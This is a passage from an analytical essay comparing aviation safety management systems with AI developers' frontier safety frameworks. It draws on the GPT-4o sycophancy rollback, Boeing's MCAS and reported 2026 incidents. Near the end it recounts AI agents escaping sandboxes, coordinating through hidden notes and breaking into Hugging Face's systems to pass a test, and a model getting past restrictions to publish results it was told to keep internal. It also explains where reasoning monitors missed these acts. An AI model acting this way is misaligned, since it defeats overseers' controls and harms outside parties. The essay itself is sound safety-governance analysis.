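After an alert, the 2013 manual calls for the airline to look for the source of the abnormal rate and take whatever action is necessary. The invented airline first breaks down the figures by airport, aircraft type and time of day, and finds that nearly all of the increase comes from evening flights into the valley. It then learns from pilots' confidential reports that the airport changed its arrival routes in December and that controllers now give permission to descend even later than before.

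The airline takes these findings into its safety performance assessment, in which it compares its performance with its own safety objectives. The accountable executive must take part in the reviews. The assessment has five purposes under Part 5:

- to ensure that people comply with the controls;
- to evaluate how the SMS is performing;
- to evaluate whether the controls are effective, and identify any that are not;
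- to identify changes in the operating environment that may bring new hazards;
- to identify new hazards.

The new arrival route has changed the operating environment, and the briefing before descent is no longer effective, so Part 5 requires the airline to repeat safety risk management. The airline analyses the route again with the later descents included, assesses the risk, and considers a new control, such as instructing crews to refuse a descent that begins too close to the airport. It must also warn air traffic controllers about the new hazard. Before using the new control, it must again judge whether the risk would be acceptable with that control in place.

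Part 5 requires a company to return to risk management when it finds a new hazard or an ineffective control. If one crew ignored the go-around rule, the airline would have to correct the problem under a separate duty to fix deficiencies found in its assessments, but would not necessarily have to repeat the whole analysis. If many crews ignored it, the airline would have good reason to regard the rule itself as an ineffective control. The schedule might leave too little time for a second attempt, for example, and reminding pilots of the rule would not change that.

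The airline must then explain the new procedure and the reasons for it to affected employees, and monitor the results. If the rate returns to about 4.0, the procedure may be working. The airline should also check whether crews are making many more go-arounds, since the procedure could have replaced one risk with another. It must keep its monitoring and assessment results for at least five years, which lets a later analyst see whether the problem has come back.

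Part 5 sets no interval for these assessments and no deadline for completing a new analysis. A company can therefore follow every step of the cycle and still be late in studying its own warnings.

### Thresholds based on performance

The alert line is a threshold, so an SMS resembles an if-then commitment in that someone decides in advance which result will require action. The two differ in what they measure and what happens next.

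An alert level is based on what has already happened in an airline's operations, whereas a capability threshold is based on what an AI model can do, which the developer tries to measure before anyone has caused the harm. Alert levels can be precise because the airline has thousands of comparable landing approaches to count. They are unsuitable for a danger that has not yet produced any minor events, because there is no past rate from which to calculate them.

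The response to an alert is also much more open than the response to a capability threshold. A developer whose model crosses a threshold is supposed to apply safeguards it has already specified, while a company whose indicator crosses an alert line investigates. According to ICAO's 2018 manual, a trigger draws the attention of decision-makers, who may then take remedial action "or not, depending on the circumstances". ICAO notes that a trigger isn't necessarily a sign of failure.

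ICAO illustrates this with a plan to halve the rate of runway excursions, in which aircraft leave the runway, from its 2018 level of 100 per million movements. The rate meets the 2019 target of fewer than 78. In 2020 it misses the target of fewer than 64 and exceeds the trigger in two consecutive reporting periods. Managers now know that performance is getting worse, but the plan does not specify which action to take.

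Leaving the response open suits a problem with many possible causes. If the company had chosen a safeguard against unstable approaches in advance, it might have picked more pilot training, which would have done little about late descents. But an open response also gives managers more freedom to explain an alert away than a well-written if-then commitment does. Part 5 limits that freedom only after the company has recognised that a hazard is new or that a control is ineffective, so much depends on the quality and honesty of the investigation.

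Indicators can also mislead when managers care too much about them. ICAO advises against setting targets for the number of safety reports, because a maximum might discourage people from reporting problems and a minimum might encourage them to report trivial ones. The 2013 manual's sample summary for an airline leaves the alert level for voluntary hazard reports to be decided. Any such level would be hard to interpret, since a higher rate may mean more hazards or more trust in the system.

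### What Amendment 2 to Annex 19 changed

In June 2025, ICAO adopted Amendment 2 to Annex 19, which revises the international standards behind these national rules and applies from 26 November 2026. One of the main changes concerns how governments measure safety. Under the previous version of the annex, each country had to establish an "acceptable level of safety performance" to be achieved through its state safety programme, the set of laws and activities with which a government manages aviation safety.

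According to ICAO's letter to member states, countries had difficulty establishing that level. The amendment replaces it with what ICAO calls more foundational requirements. A government must choose indicators that measure the safety of its aviation system and progress towards its own safety objectives. It can add qualitative evidence where needed and set targets where appropriate. A country can therefore meet the standard without declaring one overall level of safety to be acceptable.

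ICAO still defines safety as a state in which risks are reduced and controlled to an acceptable level. The change affects the performance level that a government was supposed to set for its whole aviation system.

Other changes put more weight on checking results. ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), a presentation to aviation regulators in the Middle East, shows that the amendment turns several recommendations into standards. Governments must periodically assess companies' safety management systems, monitor the companies' safety performance, and have a process for evaluating whether their own actions to reduce risk have worked. A new recommendation says governments should manage the risks created by changes at national level, much as airlines already do for changes in their operations.

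Under the amendment, companies measure their safety performance, their progress towards their objectives and the effectiveness of their controls. They also have to look for hazards at their interfaces with other organisations, such as the late descents in the example. A government may require an SMS in sectors that Annex 19 does not cover, including ground handling (loading and servicing aircraft at airports). ICAO has moved much of its advice on collecting and analysing data into a separate *Safety Intelligence Manual (Doc 10159)*.

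These changes will take time. In its impact assessment, ICAO allows two to five years for the aviation community to develop the necessary skills and notes the difficulty of finding meaningful indicators that the available data can support. This is a caution for AI, where Koessler and co-authors would like developers to limit risk directly. Even with decades of accident records, governments struggled to state an acceptable level of safety for aviation. The comparison is imperfect, because a single figure for a country's entire aviation system is more ambitious than a limit on one kind of cyberattack.

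### Does an SMS reduce accidents?

Many countries require safety management systems, but the evidence that they work, though encouraging, is limited. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of safety management systems*, published by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau in 2012, concluded that the systems appeared to reduce accidents in high-risk industries, but it found few good empirical evaluations.

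The review also could not establish whether some parts of an SMS matter more than others, although it found that management commitment and good communication affect employees' attitudes to safety. A regulator that wants to borrow only part of the design, such as confidential reporting, therefore cannot tell from this evidence how much of the benefit it would get.

The FAA's own estimates do not fill the gap. For the 2015 airline rule, the agency estimated that the benefits would range from about 92% of the costs to a little more than twice the costs. But it counted past accidents that an SMS could have mitigated, which meant assuming that companies would have found the causes in time and acted on them. A study of effectiveness would need to test that assumption.

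The FAA estimated that its 2024 extension of safety management requirements to manufacturers, charter airlines and others would cost $47.4 million a year, calculated over five years at a 7% discount rate. As in 2015, the estimate excludes the cost of fixing the hazards that companies discover. The FAA put no figure on the benefits, which it described as the value of avoided deaths, injuries, aircraft damage and investigations.

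ICAO's assessment of Amendment 2 has the same weakness. It rates every part of the amendment as positive for safety but does not estimate how many accidents any part would prevent. These judgements may well be right, but they come from organisations explaining their own decisions and are not measurements of results.

#### Why a falling accident rate does not settle the matter

Commercial aviation has become much safer over the past few decades, and the FAA acknowledges that accidents involving commercial operators have fallen. Much of that improvement came before 2018, when US airlines had to have an SMS, and some came before the FAA began its voluntary pilot project in 2007. Over the same period, airlines also bought more reliable aircraft, improved their training and fitted better warning equipment. The falling accident rate is consistent with the claim that SMS works, but these other changes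 alone could also explain it.

Serious accidents are also too rare to show much about an individual airline. If an airline without an SMS averages one serious accident every 20 years, and accidents occur independently at a steady rate, it has about a 61% chance of going ten years without one. If an SMS halves the risk, the chance rises to about 78%. Ten accident-free years are therefore likely either way and provide very little evidence about whether the SMS helped.

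Researchers can pool data from many airlines to study more accidents, but they also need a suitable comparison group. Every US airline had to have an SMS by the same date in 2018, so no similar US airlines without one remain. Comparing companies that adopted an SMS voluntarily before the deadline with those that didn't doesn't solve the problem, because the volunteers may already have cared more about safety.

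The next deadline, May 2027 for US charter airlines and air tour operators, could offer a better test because some will comply well before others. Researchers could compare how safety changes at early and late adopters, as long as they allowed for other differences between the two groups. Precursors such as unstable approaches would be easier to compare than accidents, since even a small company may have enough of them to count.

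Reports of precursor incidents can increase while an operation becomes safer, because a good SMS encourages employees to report more. Automatic flight data avoid this problem because the equipment records an unstable approach whether or not the crew reports it. But a fall in unstable approaches shows only that one route to an accident has become less likely. It gives no information about hazards for which the airline has no indicator.

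Researchers would also have to check how well each company runs its SMS. An airline can have a signed policy, a reporting system and charts while its managers make little use of the information. ICAO warns in its 2018 manual that meeting a target does not always mean safety has improved. Aviation organisations have also failed to act on warnings in time, as happened before the January 2025 collision near Washington. A study that counted every company with the right documents as having an SMS would probably underestimate what a well-run system can do, and would overestimate what regulators achieve by requiring the documents.

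## Which hazards each approach looks for

Before testing a model, an AI developer decides which dangers the tests will cover. An airline makes a similar choice when it picks its indicators, but Part 5 also requires it to address hazards it never thought to measure, whether it finds them through a pilot's report, an audit or a change of route.

### How a danger gets onto a developer's list

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company sets five conditions for the abilities it will track most closely, by testing for them when it releases models and preparing safeguards in advance:

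- OpenAI can identify a path by which the ability would lead to severe harm.
- It can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- The harm would be severe: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- The outcome would be new, in that nobody could achieve it at that scale or cost with the tools available in, for example, 2021.
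- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

In April 2025 the company judged that three areas met all five: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research.

The second condition excludes dangers that nobody can yet measure well. OpenAI puts some of these among its "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. They include models that deliberately underperform in safety tests and models that can copy themselves and resist being shut down. Anthropic's threshold for automated research in principle covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but the company currently evaluates only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess.

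Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a slightly longer list. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and a combined area for automated research and misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend). The company draws on its own catalogues of risks, its experts and outside research, and says it keeps assessing whether to add other areas. If a model reaches none of the framework's capability levels, Google DeepMind deems its risk acceptable for further development and release. That judgement covers only the four areas, and Google relies on separate policies for other risks.

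A safety management system (SMS) has no preset list of hazards. Under Part 5, a hazard does not have to be measurable or reach a minimum severity. A badly lit aircraft parking stand counts if it could foreseeably contribute to an incident.

Aviation's definition of a hazard covers only what could contribute to an aircraft accident or incident, so it excludes a leak of passengers' personal data. Because there are only a few kinds of such events, a mechanic or a pilot can usually tell what is worth reporting. A general-purpose AI model can harm its user, a stranger or an election in very different ways. A developer that wanted to copy aviation's open search for hazards would first have to decide which harms count, and that is harder for a developer than for an airline.

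### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

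OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how this happened. The company started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored early usage over the weekend, changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had several kinds of check before a release, and each had a reason for missing the problem.

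| Check | What OpenAI looked for | Why it did not stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance in maths, coding and chat, personality, general usefulness | Results were generally good, and the tests were not broad or deep enough to catch flattery |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to use | Some testers found its behaviour "slightly off", but OpenAI had not told them to look for flattery |
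| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | The users whom the model flattered were not malicious |
| Frontier risk tests, for models that might be at the frontier | Abilities such as cyberattack and making biological weapons | Flattery needs no such ability |
| Trials with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | The users seemed to like the model |

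The fault probably came from several changes acting together. OpenAI had altered how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. One change rewarded the model in training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. But the company's pre-release tests did not include one for it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model with goals so clearly different from the ones it wanted.

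That left the testers' unease as the main warning. OpenAI weighed it against the good test results and the approval of trial users, then released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. Part 5 would have required an airline in a comparable position to analyse the changed system and to have a manager with the authority to accept the risk decide whether it was acceptable. That manager might have made the same mistake, but a vague report from experienced staff would have entered the formal analysis as a possible hazard, whereas OpenAI treated it as an opinion to be weighed against the numbers.

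The update met hardly any of OpenAI's conditions for a tracked danger. The company could reverse it in days, and nothing suggests harm on the scale of thousands of deaths. Ten days before the release finished, OpenAI had also announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it was moving persuasion out of the framework. Keeping persuasion on the list would probably not have helped, because a test of whether a model can change people's minds would not detect one that agrees with them too readily.

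OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. It planned to let volunteers test models early, and promised to announce small updates along with their known limitations. These measures address the weakness that the episode exposed, but OpenAI added the sycophancy tests only after the problem had reached the public.

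A more plainly harmful case came in January 2026, when people on the social network X used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X. Editing photographs in this way doesn't give anyone a weapon or speed up research, so it would cross none of the capability thresholds described above. The harm came from a modest ability being available to a very large number of people.

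### What experience does not reveal

An SMS relies mostly on evidence from operations, which is a poor guide to a rare catastrophe that gives no warning. Suppose a fault would destroy an aircraft on average once in a million flights, without causing any minor trouble first. The invented airline with 20,000 approaches a month makes about 240,000 flights a year. It would have roughly a 79% chance of getting through a year without a crash from this fault, and until a crash happened its charts would look the same as if the fault did not exist. If the fault also caused a thousand harmless malfunctions for every crash, the airline could expect about 240 of them a year, which its staff could report.

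#### Boeing's assumption about pilots

Designers can also overlook a hazard because they assume that something else will control it. Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could trigger it.

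Boeing considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It rated such a failure in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the unwanted movement and counter it with procedures they already knew. In simulator tests, it checked how pilots responded when the software moved the tail surface that controls pitch.

In its September 2019 recommendations, the NTSB noted that Boeing's tests had not simulated the sensor fault that caused the nose to drop, which would have produced other alerts at the same time. In the real flights, the crews had to make sense of a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude while the nose kept dropping, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The Lion Air crash in October 2018 killed 189 people, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019 killed 157.

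At the time, Part 5 applied to US airlines but not to Boeing as a manufacturer. The airworthiness rules required Boeing to assess the effects of system failures before the FAA approved the design, and Boeing had to report certain failures in service. But it did not have to run a safety management system that would keep checking whether its assumptions held. The FAA's 2024 rule added that requirement.

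The new duty might have exposed the mistake. Boeing's analysis would have had to cover the pilots as well as the software. The pilots' expected reaction was in effect a risk control, so Boeing would have had a reason to examine it again once the aircraft was in service. However, Part 5 does not prescribe a test for every assumption, so engineers who all believe that pilots will respond correctly can still write that belief into an orderly analysis.

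There was also little time to correct it from experience. The best precursor to the Lion Air accident came only one flight earlier, when the same aircraft had the same fault and the crew regained control and landed. Indonesian investigators later found that the crew's written report had left out the shaking control column and the procedure they had used to stop the movement.

#### New kinds of hazard in aviation

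The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), a report on safety during major technological change, found that airlines' routine analysis mostly flags recorded values that exceed a set limit, such as an approach speed that is too high. People have to know what matters before they can set these limits. For instance, the usual criteria for a stable approach differ between aeroplanes and helicopters, and an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane fits neither set neatly. Standard measures of fuel and engine settings do not apply to electric engines.

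Software makes this harder because it does not wear out or break as a machine part does. Unless something malfunctions, it keeps doing what its programmers specified. The committee says software can therefore be dangerous when people use it outside the setting its designers had in mind, or when the specification is wrong or incomplete. MCAS is an example of the second problem, since it responded to the false reading as its designers had specified.

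The committee also warned that several components can each seem to meet their own specifications while the function they perform together gets worse. Similarly, each of OpenAI's training changes to GPT-4o looked like an improvement until the company combined them. Checking parts separately will not find this kind of fault in an aircraft or a language model.

Reports from people can fill some of these gaps. NASA's national system for confidential aviation safety reports received more than 106,000 in 2023. But the committee expects automation to make some problems harder for staff to notice. A pilot supervising a remote aircraft is less likely to notice what a pilot on board would feel. Recorders may also store which mode an autopilot was in but not which button the pilot pressed, so an investigator cannot tell whether the pilot or the system chose that mode.

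The committee recommended that the FAA decide early in design how companies should show that the data they plan to collect are suitable for monitoring a new technology, because modifying flight-critical software after approval is expensive. Here aviation's open search depends on a choice made in advance, much as a developer's list does. If nobody installs a sensor or asks the right question, a hazard may never appear in the data.

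### Ways to widen the search

AI developers can do more than rely on a fixed list of hazards or wait for harm to occur. Ziosi and colleagues point to a growing number of catalogues of AI risks, some for particular settings such as chatbots and mental health. A developer can check its own list against these, although they mostly record harms that somebody has already thought of. Ziosi and colleagues add that few people have yet applied established hazard analysis methods to frontier AI.

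#### Open-ended red-teaming

Red-teaming means having people try to make a system fail. Companies often give the testers a particular harm to look for, such as help with a cyberattack. In open-ended red-teaming, the testers choose what to explore. A 2025 framework by Campos and co-authors, adapted from practice in nuclear power and aviation, recommends open-ended red-teaming to find risks that a review of the literature would miss. A new hazard would then go to risk modelling, in which analysts work out how it could lead to harm.

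An early large trial supports part of the idea. In 2022 Ganguli and co-authors at Anthropic asked online workers to provoke language models into harmful replies, largely let them choose the type of harm, and collected nearly 39,000 attempts. The results ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical replies that involved no violence. The study did not test whether such a search would find the faults that later harm users. Its participants also set out to provoke bad behaviour, whereas flattery appears in friendly conversations.

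The expert spot checks on GPT-4o come closer to that situation. Testers working without a script sensed a problem that the formal tests missed, but they could not say precisely what it was, and OpenAI released the update anyway. Companies that want open-ended testing to affect their decisions therefore need a rule for handling uncertain findings.

Small groups of testers are also likely to miss rare faults. If a fault appears in one in every 100,000 conversations, testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 90% chance of never seeing it. If 500 million people each had one conversation in a week, about 5,000 of them would encounter it.

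#### Systematic hazard analysis with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, relies less on luck. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. For every control action, such as a command to move the tail surface, they ask when it would be unsafe, using four possibilities:

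- nobody takes the action when the situation requires it;
- someone takes it when it is dangerous;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it ends too soon or goes on too long.

Finally, they work out why each unsafe action might happen. They can find problems this way even when no part breaks, so the method suits software that follows a bad specification.

Suppose analysts had applied this method to the GPT-4o update and listed harm to vulnerable users among the losses. The control action would be releasing the update, and it would be unsafe if the new version encouraged a distressed person's worst impulses. The team might release it anyway, partly because its feedback, the ratings from trial users, measures whether people like the replies and not whether the replies are good for them. OpenAI later gave much the same explanation. The example is easier to analyze in hindsight,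 and the analysis would have missed the problem if nobody had listed that loss.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published safety argument about controlling an AI system that might act against its developer. He listed unsafe control actions in that scenario, then explored what could cause some of them. He concluded that STPA could identify causes that less structured analysis might miss, and suggested using it alongside capability thresholds to check their coverage.

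This was an exercise on paper with one scenario. It shows that the method can work on an AI system, but not how many real hazards a company would find with it, how many false leads it would have to follow, or whether the analysis could keep up with frequent releases.

### The case for a short list

Companies can reasonably defend their narrow lists because they concentrate scarce testing on harms that society cannot allow to happen even once, where learning from experience would come too late. OpenAI chose a high bar so that the most severe risks would get proportionate attention, and it argues that it may need strong safeguards against harms that have never happened. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise says its framework matches effort to severity. Anthropic says it wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and it deals with other concerns through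 its usage policy and research on AI's effects on society.

The argument for a narrow focus is strong for a pandemic caused by an engineered pathogen, because a developer can test a model for the dangerous knowledge years before anyone misuses it. Adding many lesser harms to the same process could take experts and computing power away from those tests, or lead managers to treat a warning about a weapon as one item among hundreds.

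The case for a short list of tracked risks depends on others in the company handling the remaining risks properly. After GPT-4o's flattery problem, OpenAI acknowledged that its review of general model behaviour, which covered flattery, had been less robust and less formal than its process for tracked risks. A short list is therefore a better guide to where a company should spend most of its testing budget than to which problems it should be prepared to hear about.

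OpenAI has since widened its coverage to meet Californian law and the Code, which has its own list of specified risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattack, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also uses a lower bar for severity, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI has no developed tests for manipulation and expects to deal with it mainly by monitoring models after release.

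The same framework has a route for problems that no evaluation covers. OpenAI can learn of a possible safety incident from employees, users, regulators, the press or its own monitoring, and its staff then decide whether it qualifies and how serious it is. This is much closer to an airline's hazard reporting, but it is designed for incidents, and an airline must also address conditions that have not yet caused one. Extending it to cover a tester's doubts before release would take far less work than building a new capability evaluation. In April 2025 OpenAI already had such doubts from testers and lacked only a rule requiring someone to resolve them.

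## When and where each approach checks

An AI developer can identify the right dangers and still test for them too late or in the wrong place. Airlines monitor their whole operation every day, whereas AI developers have mostly tested particular models at particular times.

### When developers test

The first frameworks set intervals for testing models. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests at least every time a model's effective compute doubled. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains from better algorithms. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning, which is further training after the main run. Anthropic's original policy called for tests at every fourfold increase and every three months. From October 2024, it required a full assessment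 after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

Tying tests to increases in compute makes them happen sooner when development speeds up. But developers can improve a finished model with better training data, prompts or tools while its compute hardly changes, and only tests at fixed time intervals would detect those gains.

Later versions rely more on events. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI tests models it plans to release, internal agents that substantially advance what its models can do, and existing models whose conditions of use change significantly. Anthropic now issues a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August report covered a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 that the company does not plan to release,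 and a schedule tied only to releases would have missed it. Signatories to the Code also run lighter evaluations at trigger points they set in advance.

An airline with a flight-data programme records data throughout every ordinary flight, so it doesn't have to choose when to check. Onboard recorders store height, speed, engine settings and many other values, some several times a second. The airline downloads the recordings, software marks the flights on which a value went outside its limit, and analysts examine those flights. ICAO's standards require international airlines to have such a programme for aeroplanes heavier than 27 tonnes. The programme is voluntary in the United States, though Part 5 still requires airlines to monitor their operations.

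The invented airline, with 20,000 approaches a month, would record about 120,000 in the six months between two tests of an AI model. These are real flights with the usual crews in the usual weather. A capability test shows how a model handles tasks the testers wrote, on a day they chose. Its one clear advantage is that it can be run before any harm occurs.

### How far a model can move between two tests

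A developer that tests at intervals needs an idea of how much a model's ability may grow in the meantime. If the ability doubles every *d* months and the developer tests every *t* months, then between tests it grows by

*growth* = 2^(*t*/*d*)

The length of task that a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, has doubled fairly regularly. In 2026, Anthropic (*When AI builds itself*) and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*), both put the doubling time at about four months. With *d* = 4, task length grows to about 2.8 times its starting value in six months and 8 times in twelve.

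This gives a rule for placing the early-warning threshold. Call the capability threshold *C* and the early-warning threshold *W*. In the worst case, a model scores just under *W* on the day of a test, so the developer does nothing until the next one. To be sure that the model is still below *C* by then, the developer needs

*W* ≤ *C* ÷ 2^(*t*/*d*)

The developer also needs time to prepare safeguards once a model has passed *W*. If that takes *L* months and work on the model continues meanwhile, the ability keeps growing, and the rule becomes

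*W* ≤ *C* ÷ 2^((*t* + *L*)/*d*)

The table gives the highest safe position for *W*, as a share of *C*, when the ability doubles every four months.

| Time between tests | Growth between tests | Highest *W* if safeguards are ready | Highest *W* if safeguards take three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 84% of *C* | 50% of *C* |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 59% of *C* | 35% of *C* |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 35% of *C* | 21% of *C* |
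| 12 months | 8 times | 13% of *C* | 7% of *C* |

Suppose a developer sets its capability threshold at tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, tests every six months and needs three months to prepare. Its warning should come when the model can do tasks of a little over eight hours, or about four hours if the tests understate the model's ability by half.

Testing more often lets a developer set *W* closer to *C*, but even with continuous testing, *W* would have to be at 59% of *C* to allow for the three months of preparation. The developer could avoid this by preparing safeguards earlier, or by stopping work on the model as soon as it passed *W*, which Google DeepMind said in 2024 it might do.

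The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. With yearly tests and safeguards already in place, *W* would have to be about 6% of *C* if the ability doubled every three months, but could be about 30% if it doubled every seven months. Developers estimate the doubling time from past models, and a wrong estimate changes *W* considerably.

A margin also requires a measurable threshold, which many frameworks lack. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. It recommends safety margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. But every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The scores reflect written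 commitments, so a company's practice may be better or worse.

### Why the calculation can mislead

The formula assumes that ability is a single quantity that grows smoothly, and task length comes closest to fitting this assumption. Karnofsky's threshold for biological weapons is based on a novice's chance of succeeding with the model's help. That chance does not obviously double every few months, so a developer would need separate evidence of how fast it was rising.

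Growth is also uneven. A doubling time describes a trend across the best models of several years, but a single company might train one major model a year and get most of that year's growth at once. If it tests the model only at the end of training, the model may already have passed both *W* and *C*.

New tools can make a model more capable without any change to the model itself, and so can running several copies together. During the July break-in at Hugging Face, agents pooled their work and reached milestones that none could have reached alone, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A test of a single agent would have underestimated what they could do. So would a test with a smaller reasoning budget, because the agents mainly responsible were using an exceptionally large amount of reasoning.

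Fine-tuning after a test can add abilities the test could not have found. Testers may also fail to draw out abilities a model already has. A developer can allow for a constant shortfall by lowering *W*, as in the example above, but it seldom knows the shortfall's size, which may change with each new model. Nearly all of these errors leave the model more capable than its score suggests, so the figures in the table are best read as upper limits for *W*.

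### What each approach covers

Under Part 5, an airline's SMS must cover the whole operation and take account of its interfaces with other organisations. It applies to hazards in the maintenance hangar and in crew training as well as those on passenger flights. Manufacturers must also cover design and production, long before a customer flies the aircraft.

Capability thresholds apply to a model, and many of the safeguards apply only when the developer releases it. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards only before deployment. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for automated research. Californian law also addresses internal use by requiring large developers to publish frameworks that describe how they manage its risks, as Stelling and colleagues note.

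A developer's active safeguards may not cover every place where its model is used. Anthropic introduced its filters against help with biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for the next eleven months those filters did not run on contractors' conversations with the models. The models had the same abilities in those conversations as in public use, but people reached them by a different route, which Anthropic's tests of the model could not have revealed.

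Developers usually rely on several layers of protection because each has flaws. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, describe layers at three stages: training, deployment, and monitoring after deployment. In a capability test, testers want to know the most a model can do, so they turn off the filters that would block dangerous work. The main remaining protection is the sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep the model's actions from affecting anything outside it. In 2026 AI companies disclosed several cases in which this protection was not enough.

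### The 2026 incidents

#### An internal model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with a model that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI had given some of its staff monitored access to the model. In one case, staff told it to report its results only inside the company, but the task included instructions for a public contest in which participants were to publish theirs. The model spent an hour getting past its sandbox restrictions and then published its results. OpenAI soon withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen it and built their own record-breaking entries on it.

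OpenAI's April 2025 framework required it to test an internal agent of this kind if the agent substantially advanced the company's abilities. The tests covered weapons, cyberattack and automated research, but not whether a model would ignore a restriction to finish its task. OpenAI acknowledged that its evaluations before deployment had missed this behaviour. Earlier models gave little warning because they tended to give up when they met a restriction.

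Monitoring of the model's everyday use did reveal the problem. OpenAI found that a series of steps could lead to a result it would never have approved, even when each step looked acceptable. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that looks at each session as a whole. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier sessions with the new safeguards, they caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. The replay used only a small set of sessions, and OpenAI assessed the results itself. Still, this is close to the cycle an airline follows when flight data reveal a weak control.

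#### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. On the same day, its security staff found evidence linking agents in its cybersecurity tests to an intrusion that Hugging Face had announced four days earlier. The agents, most of them running on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, had left their sandboxes and entered parts of Hugging Face's systems. They were looking for ways to pass a test that some of them could not pass legitimately.

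OpenAI ran the test because its framework uses measurements of a model's cyber abilities to decide which safeguards the model needs. But the framework required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and OpenAI had not yet given any model that rating. The agents therefore ran without the filters and instructions OpenAI uses for customers. In later experiments, OpenAI found that restoring the normal ChatGPT set-up could cut a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold.

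There were precursors for two months. The table draws on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training left notes for one another in a shared internal service, and some reached the internet despite restrictions | Around 26 May an internal team saw some of the notes and the internet access |
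| 26–27 June | Agents in a cybersecurity test gained administrator access to the service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the test but advised that they need not stop it |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by the agents brought the service down | Responders found the intrusion and rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again, set up a new message board and, from 11 July, entered Hugging Face's systems | The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July |

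Everything in the July attack except the target's systems had appeared earlier on a smaller scale. About six weeks before the break-in, an internal OpenAI team had seen agents communicating and using the internet without permission. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized the company's report as an account of warning signs it had missed or not acted on. On 17 July, still unaware of its role in the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

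OpenAI had monitors suited to the problem, AI systems that read the reasoning other models write out as they work and flag signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding work but not the tests in question. The company estimated that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved its monitors after studying the incident. Someone would also have had to act on the earlier alert, and the alert in June had not stopped the test.

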